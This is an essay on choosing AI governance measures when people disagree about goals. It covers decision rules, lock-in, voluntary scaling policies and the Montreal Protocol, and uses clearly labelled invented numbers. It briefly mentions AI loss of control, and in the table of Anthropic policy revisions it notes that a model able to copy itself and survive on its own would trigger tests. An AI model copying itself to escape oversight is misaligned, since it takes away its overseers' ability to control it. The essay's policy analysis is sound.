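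Other people want the same end state but push in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly everything people can) mentions one proposal to use export controls to reduce China's access to computing power, and another to remove them so that China stays dependent on American chips. Supporters of both may want the United States to end up able to set the terms. They disagree about whether Chinese companies without American chips would fall behind or learn to make good ones. Evidence such as how fast Chinese chip factories are improving could help answer that question.

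Finally, people can agree on all the facts but weigh the same risks differently, and further research on AI can't settle that disagreement. In an invented example, two officials are considering whether to merge all advanced AI development into one state project. They agree that this would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 6% and raise the chance of a dictatorship from 5% to 12%. An official who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should oppose the merger, because it removes four points of risk and adds seven. An official who thinks loss of control is twice as bad should support it, because the four points then count as eight.

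A simple way to tell whether people disagree about facts or about what matters is to ask each side what it would recommend if the other side's forecasts were correct. If the recommendation changes, they disagree about facts.

People may not settle even factual disagreements in time to make a decision. Convergence Analysis describes a tournament where the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. They debated for months and had incentives to persuade one another, but the specialists still gave much higher estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI than the superforecasters did.

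### Agreeing on an act without agreeing on the reason

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) explained how people who disagree about basic values can still run a legal system together by making what he called incompletely theorized agreements. In the kind that interested him most, people agree on a particular result and a modest reason for it but leave the deeper principle unsettled. For example, people may support protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, want stable ecosystems, or think an obscure plant might contain a useful medicine.

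Sunstein's best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members ranked crimes differently. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in punishment to the number of crimes. The commission gave up on a general theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past. It gave specific reasons wherever it departed from them.

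This approach saves time and lets people change their minds later. It also makes defeat easier to accept. In Sunstein's words, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has officially rejected their deepest beliefs.

*Bridging the gap* (Maas and Stix, 2021) proposed using such agreements to help AI policy researchers who worry about near-term problems cooperate with those who worry about long-term ones. Funders already cooperate with people who don't share their reasons. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser reported that the vast majority of Open Philanthropy's grants in the field had supported people who, as far as he knew, weren't sympathetic to longtermism, and some of whom may never have heard of it.

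Agreement doesn't guarantee a good result. Sunstein acknowledged that the Sentencing Commission might have copied the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges. He also thought the method worked better in law, where judges who dislike a precedent usually still have to follow it. AI policy has few precedents that everyone must accept. He didn't want politics to avoid large theories altogether, since they have contributed to causes such as the women's movement and environmentalism. Campaigners who never argue for a larger goal may win some modest laws without making the public want more.

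In another kind of incompletely theorized agreement, people agree on a general principle but leave its application open, which is less useful for choosing an intervention. Sunstein notes that legislators have often been able to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing on vague requirements, such as that rules be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". Others then have to decide what those words require. A law demanding "adequate security" from AI developers would likewise leave the disagreement for a regulator to settle.

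Coalitions built on a specific act can break too. Suppose three groups support a law requiring developers to protect their models from theft. A defence ministry wants to keep secrets from a rival country. Supporters of an international agreement don't want anyone to run a stolen model out of inspectors' sight. Campaigners for defensive technology are afraid of criminals. The three can agree on locks, passwords and staff checks, but they will probably split over whether to let foreign inspectors into a data centre, because the ministry will regard the inspectors as spies.

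The coalition might also break over cost, or because one member's reason for joining disappears. For example, if the rival country builds a better model, the ministry has fewer secrets worth protecting. Before they commit, the members should ask one another which clause, price or event would make them leave. They can then settle the most dangerous clauses early, or at least decide who will settle them.

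### Nine visions of success

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compared nine "strategic visions" to find out which policy objectives still make sense when people disagree about the larger plan. A strategic vision, in their usage, is a person's overall view of how to get safely through the arrival of powerful AI.

The visions differ in how much governments intervene, how concentrated AI development is, and how countries relate to one another. According to BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a course guide, the study maps them on two axes, one from private to government control and the other from centralized to distributed development. The IAPS researchers rated each vision red, yellow or green on its feasibility and on its effect on the three dangers from the first section: loss of control, war and concentrated power.

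They describe these ratings as subjective, and the colours can't be added up. A vision with three greens and a red for takeover might be worse than one with four yellows, because a single catastrophe could cancel all its advantages.

Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all the visions, because a thief who copies a powerful model can ruin a state project, a regulated market or a treaty. Widening America's lead over China depends more on the vision, and looks less valuable under those that try to preserve an international balance of power. A funder who doesn't know which vision is right therefore has a better reason to pay for security than for a larger lead. The funder still has to estimate how much good the money would do, because something can be desirable under almost all the visions and have only a small benefit.

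Delaney and colleagues also identify "cruxes", uncertain facts that affect which visions are achievable and desirable. Examples are how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power between countries. People who seem to disagree about goals may therefore be disagreeing partly about forecasts.

How soon transformative AI will arrive and how hard it will be to align matter especially when choosing between three broad global strategies. Under cooperative development, national and international rules help trustworthy developers stay ahead, and their systems protect everyone else from dangerous AI. Under strategic advantage, one country or alliance takes charge of its AI companies and races to a dominant position. The third strategy is a global moratorium enforced by inspections.

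| Strategy | When its case is strongest | Main weakness | Changing course later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | AI arrives slowly, especially if alignment is easy | Rules and institutions take years to build | Fairly easy, since governments can tighten the rules or centralize development |
| Strategic advantage | AI arrives within about five years and alignment isn't very hard | A single corrupt or mistaken project could cause a catastrophe | Hard, since a race destroys trust between countries |
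| Global moratorium | Alignment is very hard and there is little time | Countries must give up large benefits | Possible, but progress could be very fast if chips kept improving meanwhile |

If nobody can control AI, a country gains little by building it first. If alignment is easy and AI will arrive soon, misuse and war become the larger worries, and new international institutions might come too late to help. If AI is twenty or more years away, cooperation looks attractive even when alignment is hard, because researchers have time to make progress.

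The size of the lead also matters. In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh argues that a dominant power needs either a large lead or AI that is easy to control, so that it has time to make its systems safe before using them. A small lead might be enough if AI progress were fast enough to quickly turn it into a large one. That would help the leader dominate its rivals but wouldn't by itself make the leader's systems safe.

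These factors have to be considered together. Convergence Analysis points out that someone might prefer AI to arrive in twenty years instead of five, but prefer the earlier date if alignment turned out to be easy. The number of combinations grows quickly. One study it reviews, of European competition law, used factors that could combine in 486 ways. Another used 14 factors, which produced more than 15 million scenarios. That study used an expert survey and a computer to reduce these to four.

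Nobody can assess a policy by hand in 15 million scenarios. Robust decision making is a method for planning under deep uncertainty in which analysts have a computer test a policy in thousands of scenarios, then look for what the failures have in common. A small foundation can do something similar on paper by asking which two or three facts would reverse its choice.

### Scoring three measures under three goals

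Suppose a foundation can fund only one of three measures, and its board members disagree about the goal. One wants a single country to lead safely, another wants a binding international agreement, and a third wants defensive technology to stay ahead of dangerous uses. The scores below are invented. A positive score means the measure helps reach the goal, and a negative score means it gets in the way.

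| Measure | One country leads safely | Binding agreement | Defences stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer security | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Widening a national lead | 6 | −4 | 1 |
| Treaty verification | −1 | 5 | 4 |

Treaty verification means checking whether countries are keeping an agreement. It scores −1 under the first goal because inspections might expose the leader's secrets, but 4 under the third because governments may need inspections to slow the most dangerous uses while defenders catch up.

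The board can compare the measures in several ways, which lead to different choices.

| Measure | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer security | 2.67 | 2.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Widening a national lead | 1 | −1 | −4 | 9 |
| Treaty verification | 2.67 | 3.6 | −1 | 7 |

The averages are expected values. The board multiplies each score by the weight of its goal and adds the results. If the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, verification gets (0.2 × −1) + (0.6 × 5) + (0.2 × 4), or 3.6. A weight may represent the probability that a goal is the right one, or the share of influence that its supporters have. The board should decide which it means, because a good argument can change a probability, but shares of influence are set by bargaining.

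Expected value counts every score and gives more weight to the goals that seem more likely to be right. It suits a large foundation that makes many separate grants, because gains on some can make up for losses on others.

It can also show the board which arguments to skip. Choosing verification instead of security loses 4 points under the first goal and gains 2 under each of the others. If w is the weight of the first goal, the expected gain is

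2(1 − w) − 4w = 2 − 6w

Verification therefore beats security when w is less than a third, and the two tie at exactly a third. Board members can disagree about how to divide the remaining weight between the agreement and the defences without affecting this comparison.

The scores need a common scale. If the supporter of national leadership doubles every score in the first column, the equal-weight averages become 3.67 for security, 3 for the national lead and 2.33 for verification. Verification drops from joint first to last, although nobody has learned anything new. The board could prevent this by rescaling each column so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Verification then wins with an average of 0.67, against 0.56 for security and 0.33 for the lead. Rescaling stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it gives someone who barely cares about the choice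 as much weight as someone who thinks it is vital.

The other approach is to minimize the largest regret. For each goal, the board calculates a measure's regret by subtracting its score from the best available score. The best scores are 6, 5 and 4, so security's regrets are 3, 2 and 2, the national lead's are 0, 9 and 3, and verification's are 7, 0 and 0. The board chooses security because its largest regret is only 3.

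The board can use this rule without agreeing on weights, which helps when its members are divided over them. The rule also helps hold a coalition together because it limits how much any member's goal can lose from the choice. The board could instead compare the measures' lowest scores and would again choose security, but that comparison ignores how much a measure could achieve when things go well.

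A weakness of choosing by regret is that a measure the board rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose somebody also proposes publishing the weights of every advanced model, which scores −5, −5 and 12. This might greatly help researchers who build defences but would damage both other goals. The best possible score under the third goal is now 12, so security's largest regret rises from 3 to 10 and verification's from 7 to 8. The new measure's largest regret is 11, so by this rule the board should reject it and switch from security to verification. Expected values don't have this problem, since adding a measure leaves the averages of the others unchanged.

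The board has to choose between limiting regret and maximizing expected value only when the two rules favor different options. The choice should then depend on what the board most needs. A coalition that would collapse if one member felt betrayed has a good reason to limit regret. A single funder who has thought hard about the weights should rely more on expected value, and should write down the weight at which the decision would change.

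### Is a robust measure strong enough?

A measure is robust if it is good, or at least acceptable, under many goals or forecasts. Developer security is robust in this example, as it is in the IAPS study. But people looking for robust measures can end up choosing ones that are too weak to matter.

The regret rule can even favour doing nothing. Doing nothing scores 0 under all three goals, so its regrets are 6, 5 and 4. Its largest regret, 6, is smaller than verification's 7, even though verification has a much better average. If the board had to choose between the two by this rule, with regret still measured against the scores of the other measures, it would do nothing.

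The Institute for Law & AI's strategy of preparing to regulate is a useful test of whether people who disagree about the goal can agree on an intervention. People with many different goals could accept a reporting rule that takes a few emails a year, partly because it doesn't require any company to stop doing anything.

Whether that is a serious fault depends on the danger. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that ten modest measures each reduce the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Together they reduce it by five points, which is well worthwhile. But suppose catastrophe is certain unless governments can halt a dangerous training run within a day. Ten measures that don't give governments that power might achieve nothing. A funder should therefore ask whether partial success would reduce the danger before settling for robust measures.

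Supporters can reply that weak measures often make stronger ones easier to adopt later. A government can't halt a training run that it doesn't know about, so the emails may be the first step. The reply is convincing when somebody can name the stronger measure and explain how the weaker one would help.

Robustness also depends on which goals the table includes. Without the supporter of national leadership, verification outscores security under both remaining goals, 5 to 3 and 4 to 2, so nobody would need a compromise. If the board added someone who thinks everyone should have access to the most powerful models, security might score −4 under that person's goal and no longer look robust.

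Someone can also influence the result by splitting a goal into several versions. If the board counts a treaty with inspections and a treaty with a shared research centre as separate goals, and gives both the same scores, there are four equally weighted columns. Verification then averages 3.25 and security 2.75, although they tied before. Splitting the first goal instead would put security ahead, with 2.75 to verification's 1.75. Splitting a goal this way doesn't change the result under the regret rule, because copying a column doesn't change the largest regret.

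Counting how many of the nine IAPS visions a policy suits is therefore risky, because the visions aren't equally likely and several may be variations on one idea. They also focus on takeover, war and concentrated power. Someone mainly concerned with how employers and banks use AI to judge people might want entirely different rows and columns. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of competing visions of AI's future, argues that such narratives contain assumptions about risk and can narrow the range of policies governments consider. MacAskill's list of conditions for a viatopia had a similar problem, because it suited people who doubt their own values better than people who don't.

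A board can't include every goal, but it can ask an outsider to add one goal and one measure to the table before it does any arithmetic. It can also remove each goal in turn to see whether the choice changes. If a measure wins only when one particular goal is included, the board should discuss whether that goal deserves so much influence.

### When useful work does harm

Some critics think that even widely supported work can make matters worse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports a finding from research on competition in AI that investing in safety can increase overall risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

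Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would release one system with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. Safety research halves that chance to 5%, and the developer feels confident enough to release three such systems. If the accidents are independent, the public's risk of at least one rises from 10% to about 14% (1 − 0.95³), even though each system is safer.

Developer security could do harm in a similar way. A company that no longer fears theft might build a more dangerous model than it otherwise would. Better security could also strengthen the few companies that already lead, which would worry people who fear concentrated power.

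These are reasons to revise the scores, and the board can check whether a revision would change its choice. If security's score under the goal of a binding agreement falls from 3 to 0, its equal-weight average falls to 1.67, and verification becomes the better choice by that rule. Security's largest regret rises to 5, which is still lower than verification's 7. The two would tie on regret only if the score fell to −2, so a small side effect wouldn't change the board's choice under the regret rule.

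A funder can also choose safety work that gives developers less reason to hurry. A test that reveals a dangerous ability may delay a model's release, especially if the law requires the developer to act on the result, whereas research on reliability also helps to sell the model. The funder can combine the work with a condition, such as a fixed testing period that the company can't shorten because it feels safer. Where such a condition is impossible, near-universal approval of the work is weak evidence that it helps.

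### Making several incompatible bets

People who find robust measures too weak sometimes recommend spreading effort across several bolder plans, even if those plans conflict. One group might work on a treaty and another on helping a trusted country lead. With this approach, nobody has to persuade the whole field to accept a compromise, and a surprise that ruins one plan may leave another intact.

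The benefit of dividing effort among several plans depends on how much they interfere with each other. Suppose a field can put all its effort into one plan with a 30% chance of success, or divide it among three plans with independent chances of 15% each. At least one of the three would succeed 39% of the time. But if the plans undermined one another enough to reduce each one's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds would fall to 27%, and the single plan would be better. The plans' failures also need to have different causes, as with the backups in a single plan.

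In the foundation's table, splitting the money between widening the national lead and treaty verification would score worse on average than spending it all on security. If half the money buys half the effect, the split scores 2.5, 0.5 and 2.5, an average of 1.83, while security alone averages 2.67. Much of the treaty money would go towards undoing damage from the race the foundation was also funding.

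Preparing for incompatible plans is usually safer than carrying them all out. The foundation could pay one team to design inspections and another to work out how a leading country should use its advantage, then fully support only one plan once it became clear which goal was right. If each goal were equally likely to be right and the board could always switch to the best measure in time, the average would rise to (6 + 5 + 4) ÷ 3, or 5, minus the cost of the unused preparations. This is the best case, because a disagreement about values may never end and evidence about the facts may arrive too late.

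A small funder should also look at what others are funding. If most of the field's money goes to security, another security grant may add little, while the first serious study of treaty verification could be much more useful. The funder doesn't need to balance its own grants if the field is balanced. Specializing may also make its work more credible. If foreign negotiators learned that one foundation was paying for both treaty inspections and a plan to outpace their country, they would have good reason to distrust its inspectors.

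## Checking whether an early step blocks a later one

Choosing one measure often changes the prospects of the others, and a board that scores each measure separately ignores this. For example, the weak transparency law could help or hinder a later agreement on inspections. Economists call this path dependence, or lock-in when the outcome is very hard to reverse.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

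*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the standard model of lock-in. Two technologies, A and B, compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, some preferring A and others B. At first, everyone chooses their favourite. If chance brings a long enough run of buyers who prefer A, it becomes so useful that even those who prefer B choose it, and from then on A's lead can only grow.

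Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. Buyers get 4 extra points of value from the one they prefer, and each adopter makes a technology worth 1 point more to later buyers. Once either technology is five adopters ahead, every later buyer chooses it. Reaching that lead takes only 25 buyers on average, and each technology has a 50% chance of getting there first. A sponsor who pays the first two buyers to choose A raises its chance to 70%. But once A is 100 adopters ahead, a sponsor of B would have to pay even a buyer who prefers B more than 96 points to choose it.

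Arthur concluded that the winning technology may be the worse one, that people can't predict the winner from supply and demand alone, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not displace the winner. Expectations can strengthen the effect, because people who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it sooner.

A widely adopted option can gain an advantage from its users as well as from cheaper production. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when its neighbours use it too. Rules work similarly. Once ten AI companies use the same template for safety reports, even a bad one, auditors learn it, lawyers write guides to it, and the eleventh company saves money by copying it.

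The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned the most common layout, offices bought machines their typists could use, and typing schools taught the layout that offices had. Few people adopted the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936, although David reported US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. IIASA, the research institute where Arthur wrote an early version of the model, also describes QWERTY as an inefficient layout that won.

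Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy experiments badly designed and suspected that Dvorak had been involved in them. In a 1956 government study, typists who had switched to Dvorak's layout improved more slowly with further practice than those who had stayed with QWERTY. If the two layouts are about equally good, the keyboard is evidence that early choices persist, but not that their persistence does any harm.

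In later work, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that an early choice is a real failure only if people could have known of a better, attainable alternative at the time. They thought such cases were rare in markets, because the owner of a better product can profit by helping customers switch. But nobody owns a better law, and citizens can't switch to it one at a time. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is especially prone to path dependence, partly because those who gain power from a rule can use it to defend the rule. The doubts about keyboards are therefore only limited reassurance that an early AI policy won't block a better one later.

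### When a partial improvement makes things worse

An early step can also do immediate harm, even if it satisfies one of the conditions of an ideal arrangement. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one condition of the optimum cannot be met, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy. Meeting more of them may even make things worse. The usual example is a monopoly that pollutes. Competition is normally better than monopoly, but if nobody can control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may increase output and harm more people through pollution.

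AI regulation could have the same problem. Suppose an ideal system combines inspections of developers with heavy fines for dangerous models. Let x be the shortfall in inspections and y the shortfall in fines, each running from 0 (ideal) to 1 (none at all), and let the loss compared with the ideal be

x² + y² − xy

With full inspections (x = 0), the loss is y², so the best policy is the full fine (y = 0). If inspections are impossible (x = 1), the loss becomes 1 + y² − y, which is lowest at half the full fine (y = ½). The loss there is 0.75, compared with 1 for either the full fine or no fine. The reason could be that a company nobody inspects will stop looking for dangers if finding one is expensive enough.

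The last term, −xy, makes the value of meeting one condition depend on whether the other is met. Without it, each condition would be worth meeting regardless of the other. Gaus's model of interacting institutions has the same kind of dependence, but the theorem applies even to someone who never intends to take another step. The theorem removes the presumption that a policy must be an improvement because the ideal world would have it, though it doesn't show that partial reforms usually fail. A campaigner therefore has to examine how the policy would work without the other policies that would accompany it in the ideal world.

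### Meeting a near target and missing a later one

Climate economists have worked out a clear example of an early step blocking a later one. Governments often rank ways of cutting emissions by cost and start with the cheapest. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte (2013), in *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures*, tested this approach in a model with two measures, "cheap" (for example, more efficient petrol engines) and "deep" (for example, a switch to electric cars).

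| | Cheap | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per tonne of carbon dioxide | $30 | $60 |
| Largest possible cut, in billion tonnes a year | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Fastest growth of the cut, in billion tonnes a year, each year | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Years needed for the full effect | 25 | 70 |

The modelled economy emits 5 billion tonnes a year and must cut that by 0.75 billion by 2020. A planner who considers only this target starts in 2010, relies mainly on the cheap measure and spends $28 billion. A planner who must also cut emissions by 3.75 billion tonnes a year by 2050 starts the deep measure in 2006, uses only that measure before 2020 and spends $112 billion to reach the same 2020 target. Both totals are discounted, meaning later spending counts for less.

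After 2020 the first planner can no longer reach the 3.75 billion tonnes of cuts needed. The cheap measure can never cut more than 1.5 billion tonnes, and the deep measure, if it starts in 2021, adds only another 1.5 billion after thirty years of growth at full speed. More money can't close the gap, because the model limits how fast each measure can grow. Counting the small amount of the deep measure that the first planner needs before 2020 would raise the total only from 3 billion to about 3.15 billion.

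The cheap measure met the near-term target, which removed the reason to start the slow, deep measure while there was still time, even though it did no damage to the deep measure itself. Measured in tonnes, progress in 2020 would have been the same under both plans.

Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte chose these numbers for illustration and had no reliable data on how fast the measures could spread, so their model shows that such a trap is possible, not how common it is. Later work used more realistic inputs. In *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017) took costs and potentials from the UN's climate panel. The best plan in their model spent $300 billion in the first year, against $100 billion in a traditional model that ignores how long the work takes. *Marginal Abatement Cost Curves and Quality of Emission Reductions* re-examined a cost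 ranking for Brazil and found that choosing measures in that order would lead to too much investment in refinery efficiency and too little in clean transport.

Because it looks further ahead, the second planner spends an extra $84 billion, much of which may be wasted if a later government drops the 2050 target. If there is a 50% chance that the target will be dropped, keeping it within reach has to be worth at least $168 billion, after subtracting the later costs of meeting it, to justify the extra spending.

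VoxEU's *Climate policy when starting most expensive option makes sense* recommends planning backward from the long-term objective, sector by sector. A colleague who wants an international agreement on AI by 2033, and needs five years to prepare for it, would have to start by 2028. A reporting law that satisfies parliament until 2030 wouldn't forbid this work, but preparation would start too late to meet her date.

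### The 2023 dispute over voluntary policies

AI companies' voluntary safety policies raise the same question about a real intervention. In such a policy, a company announces how it will test its models and what it will do if they become dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy used triggers like those flood planners use. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, the company had to have stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

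Anthropic (2026) has since said it hoped the policy would force the company itself to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped rivals would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards and then inform laws. When a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. By the time the necessary safeguards became too demanding for one company, governments would be helping to coordinate them.

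Critics expected responsible scaling policies to get in the way of stronger measures. Leahy and Gabe, who wanted all progress towards AGI to stop, complained that many people in AI safety privately agreed with them but publicly promoted responsible scaling. They said that, as a result, the people they lobbied kept telling them that they held a minority view and that there was an acceptable way to continue. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that helped develop the idea, had called it a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. In the critics' view, this middle ground made a halt look extreme and gave companies an alternative to cite when anyone proposed a halt.

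Leahy and Gabe also accused the policies' supporters of lying. One reader answered that a person can honestly want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 because it is more achievable. That answers the accusation of dishonesty but not the strategic complaint, since winning $15 could still make $20 harder to get. Another reader pointed out that a company that has just accepted an investor's promise of $4 billion has a strong incentive to decide that its model is still below the threshold.

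Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, defended the policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He didn't think voluntary commitments would be enough, but he expected them to make effective regulation more likely. He wrote that he would have significant reservations if he thought they made it harder. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that a pause with stated conditions for starting and ending is easier to win than an open-ended one. Christiano and the critics largely agreed about what to ask of a voluntary policy but made opposite forecasts of its effect on binding rules.

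### What followed

The first part of the defenders' forecast came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and legislators then copied the format. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all call for the largest developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for this, but GovAI, an outside research organisation, also describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws.

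However, the legislators borrowed the documentation requirements more than the promise to stop. SB 53, which California's governor signed in 2025, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Signing the European code is voluntary, though it is one way to comply with a binding law. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that would have forbidden the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's disclosure rules. An existing weaker law can make it easier to weaken a stronger bill in negotiations.

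Meanwhile, Anthropic changed the policy itself. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the main revisions.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer automatically triggers stronger safeguards, only further tests |
| May 2025 | The security standard for the next level of models no longer has to stop theft by sophisticated insiders |
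| February 2026 | A complete rewrite separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do |
| April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies that it may pause even where it has made no commitment to |
| July 2026 | Anthropic revises its threshold for AI that automates AI research, which has proved hard to define |

The February 2026 rewrite removed the general promise to pause. In the July version, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained catastrophic risk. The first commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Outside these situations,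 it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models. The think tank RAND had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the security services.

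These explanations bear directly on the 2023 dispute. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade others to act, but a company unsure whether its own model has crossed it can't make a strong case to a parliament. Voluntary policies led to disclosure laws but mostly not to binding limits.

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on what other companies did. In April 2025 OpenAI had also made its safeguards conditional, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

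If the promise to pause made a law seem less urgent, it reduced some of the pressure for one, and then the promise itself didn't last. But nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the policies. The leading companies already had such policies when California's legislature passed SB 1047, the stronger bill that the governor vetoed, so the policies hadn't made legislators unwilling to pass a law.

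Anthropic has since returned to combining voluntary steps with arguments for legislation. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which presents the company's voluntary actions as steps towards proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of these principles, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. Anthropic's policy page, updated two days after the pause, still listed the July text as the current version (Anthropic, 2026), so the company paused without adding a new commitment to its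 policy.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Suppose, with invented values, that a binding law is worth 10 and has a 40% chance of passing, so its expected value is 4. A campaigner could also promote a voluntary code, which is worth 1 and has an 80% chance of being adopted by companies. If adopting the code didn't affect the law, promoting it would add 0.8.

Now let q be the law's chance of passing once companies have adopted the code. If they reject the code, the law's chance stays at 40%. The total expected value is

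0.8 × (1 + 10q) + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 + 8q

| Effect of adopting the code | Law's chance after adoption | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Companies use the code as an argument against the law | 25% | 3.6 |
| Break-even | 30% | 4.0 |
| No effect | 40% | 4.8 |
| The code prepares the way for the law | 50% | 5.6 |

Promoting the code is worthwhile as long as the law would still have more than a 30% chance of passing if companies adopted the code. The largest acceptable drop in the law's chance is the code's value divided by the law's, which here is one tenth, or 10 percentage points. The probability that companies will adopt the code changes the size of the expected gain or loss but not the break-even point.

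This assumes the code keeps its full value after the law passes. If the law makes the code redundant, the break-even chance rises to a third, because the code contributes nothing in cases where the law passes.

A campaigner may not know whether the code would help or hurt the law's chances. If the code would leave the law with either a 25% or a 50% chance of passing, promoting it is worthwhile unless the campaigner is more than 80% sure of the lower figure. That threshold favours the code, but it depends heavily on the value of the law. If the law is worth 50 instead of 10, a drop of just 2 percentage points in its chances cancels the code's benefit, and no poll or expert could detect a drop that small. Someone who thinks only a binding halt can prevent extinction should therefore be far more suspicious of a voluntary code than someone who expects the code itself to greatly reduce the risk,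 even if both make the same political forecasts.

Changing the code may be better than accepting or rejecting it. Suppose the campaigner insists that the companies publicly support a law within two years. This demand lowers the code's chance of adoption from 80% to 60%, but raises the law's chance of passing after adoption from 25% to 45%. The total becomes 0.6 × (1 + 4.5) + 0.4 × 4, or 4.9, which is higher than the total for either the original code or no code.

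### A weak treaty that grew stronger

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for starting small. Governments signed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which would have slowed the damage without ending it. In 1990 the members agreed to stop using them almost entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

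The negotiators had made the treaty easy to strengthen. Members had to reassess the controls at least every four years, using the latest science. A two-thirds majority could tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, provided it represented enough of the world's consumption. The new limits bound every member without further ratification. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and in 1990 they created a fund to help poorer countries switch away from the controlled chemicals.

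The treaty also changed companies' interests. It gave chemical manufacturers a reason to develop substitutes, and a manufacturer with a substitute to sell benefits from a ban. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

AI is a harder case than CFCs. A fairly small number of factories made CFCs, affordable substitutes appeared, and militaries did not expect CFCs to give them an advantage in war. The Montreal Protocol was also binding from the start, so it is good evidence for beginning with a weak treaty that members can easily tighten, but much weaker evidence for beginning with a promise that companies can withdraw.

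### Telling a first step from a substitute

Supporters of a weak measure nearly always call it a first step. The following questions help to check:

- **Does it come back for review?** A fixed date and an easy way to tighten the rules, as in the Montreal Protocol, keep the subject open. A review that produces only a report does much less, and a clause that stops other governments from going further points towards a substitute.
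- **Who will want more once it exists?** A reporting law can create auditors, trained officials and companies that have paid for safeguards and want their rivals to pay too. If the only people who gain are companies using the measure to fend off regulation, it creates a constituency against the next step.
- **Will the investment carry over?** People dislike abandoning what they have paid for. Secure data centres remain useful under a stricter law, so money spent on them makes that law cheaper to obey. A compliance department built around a lenient template gives its company a reason to defend the template.
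- **Does it start the slow work?** This is the lesson of the emissions model. A code that leads companies to build inspection equipment saves years, whereas one that asks only for documents may use those years up.
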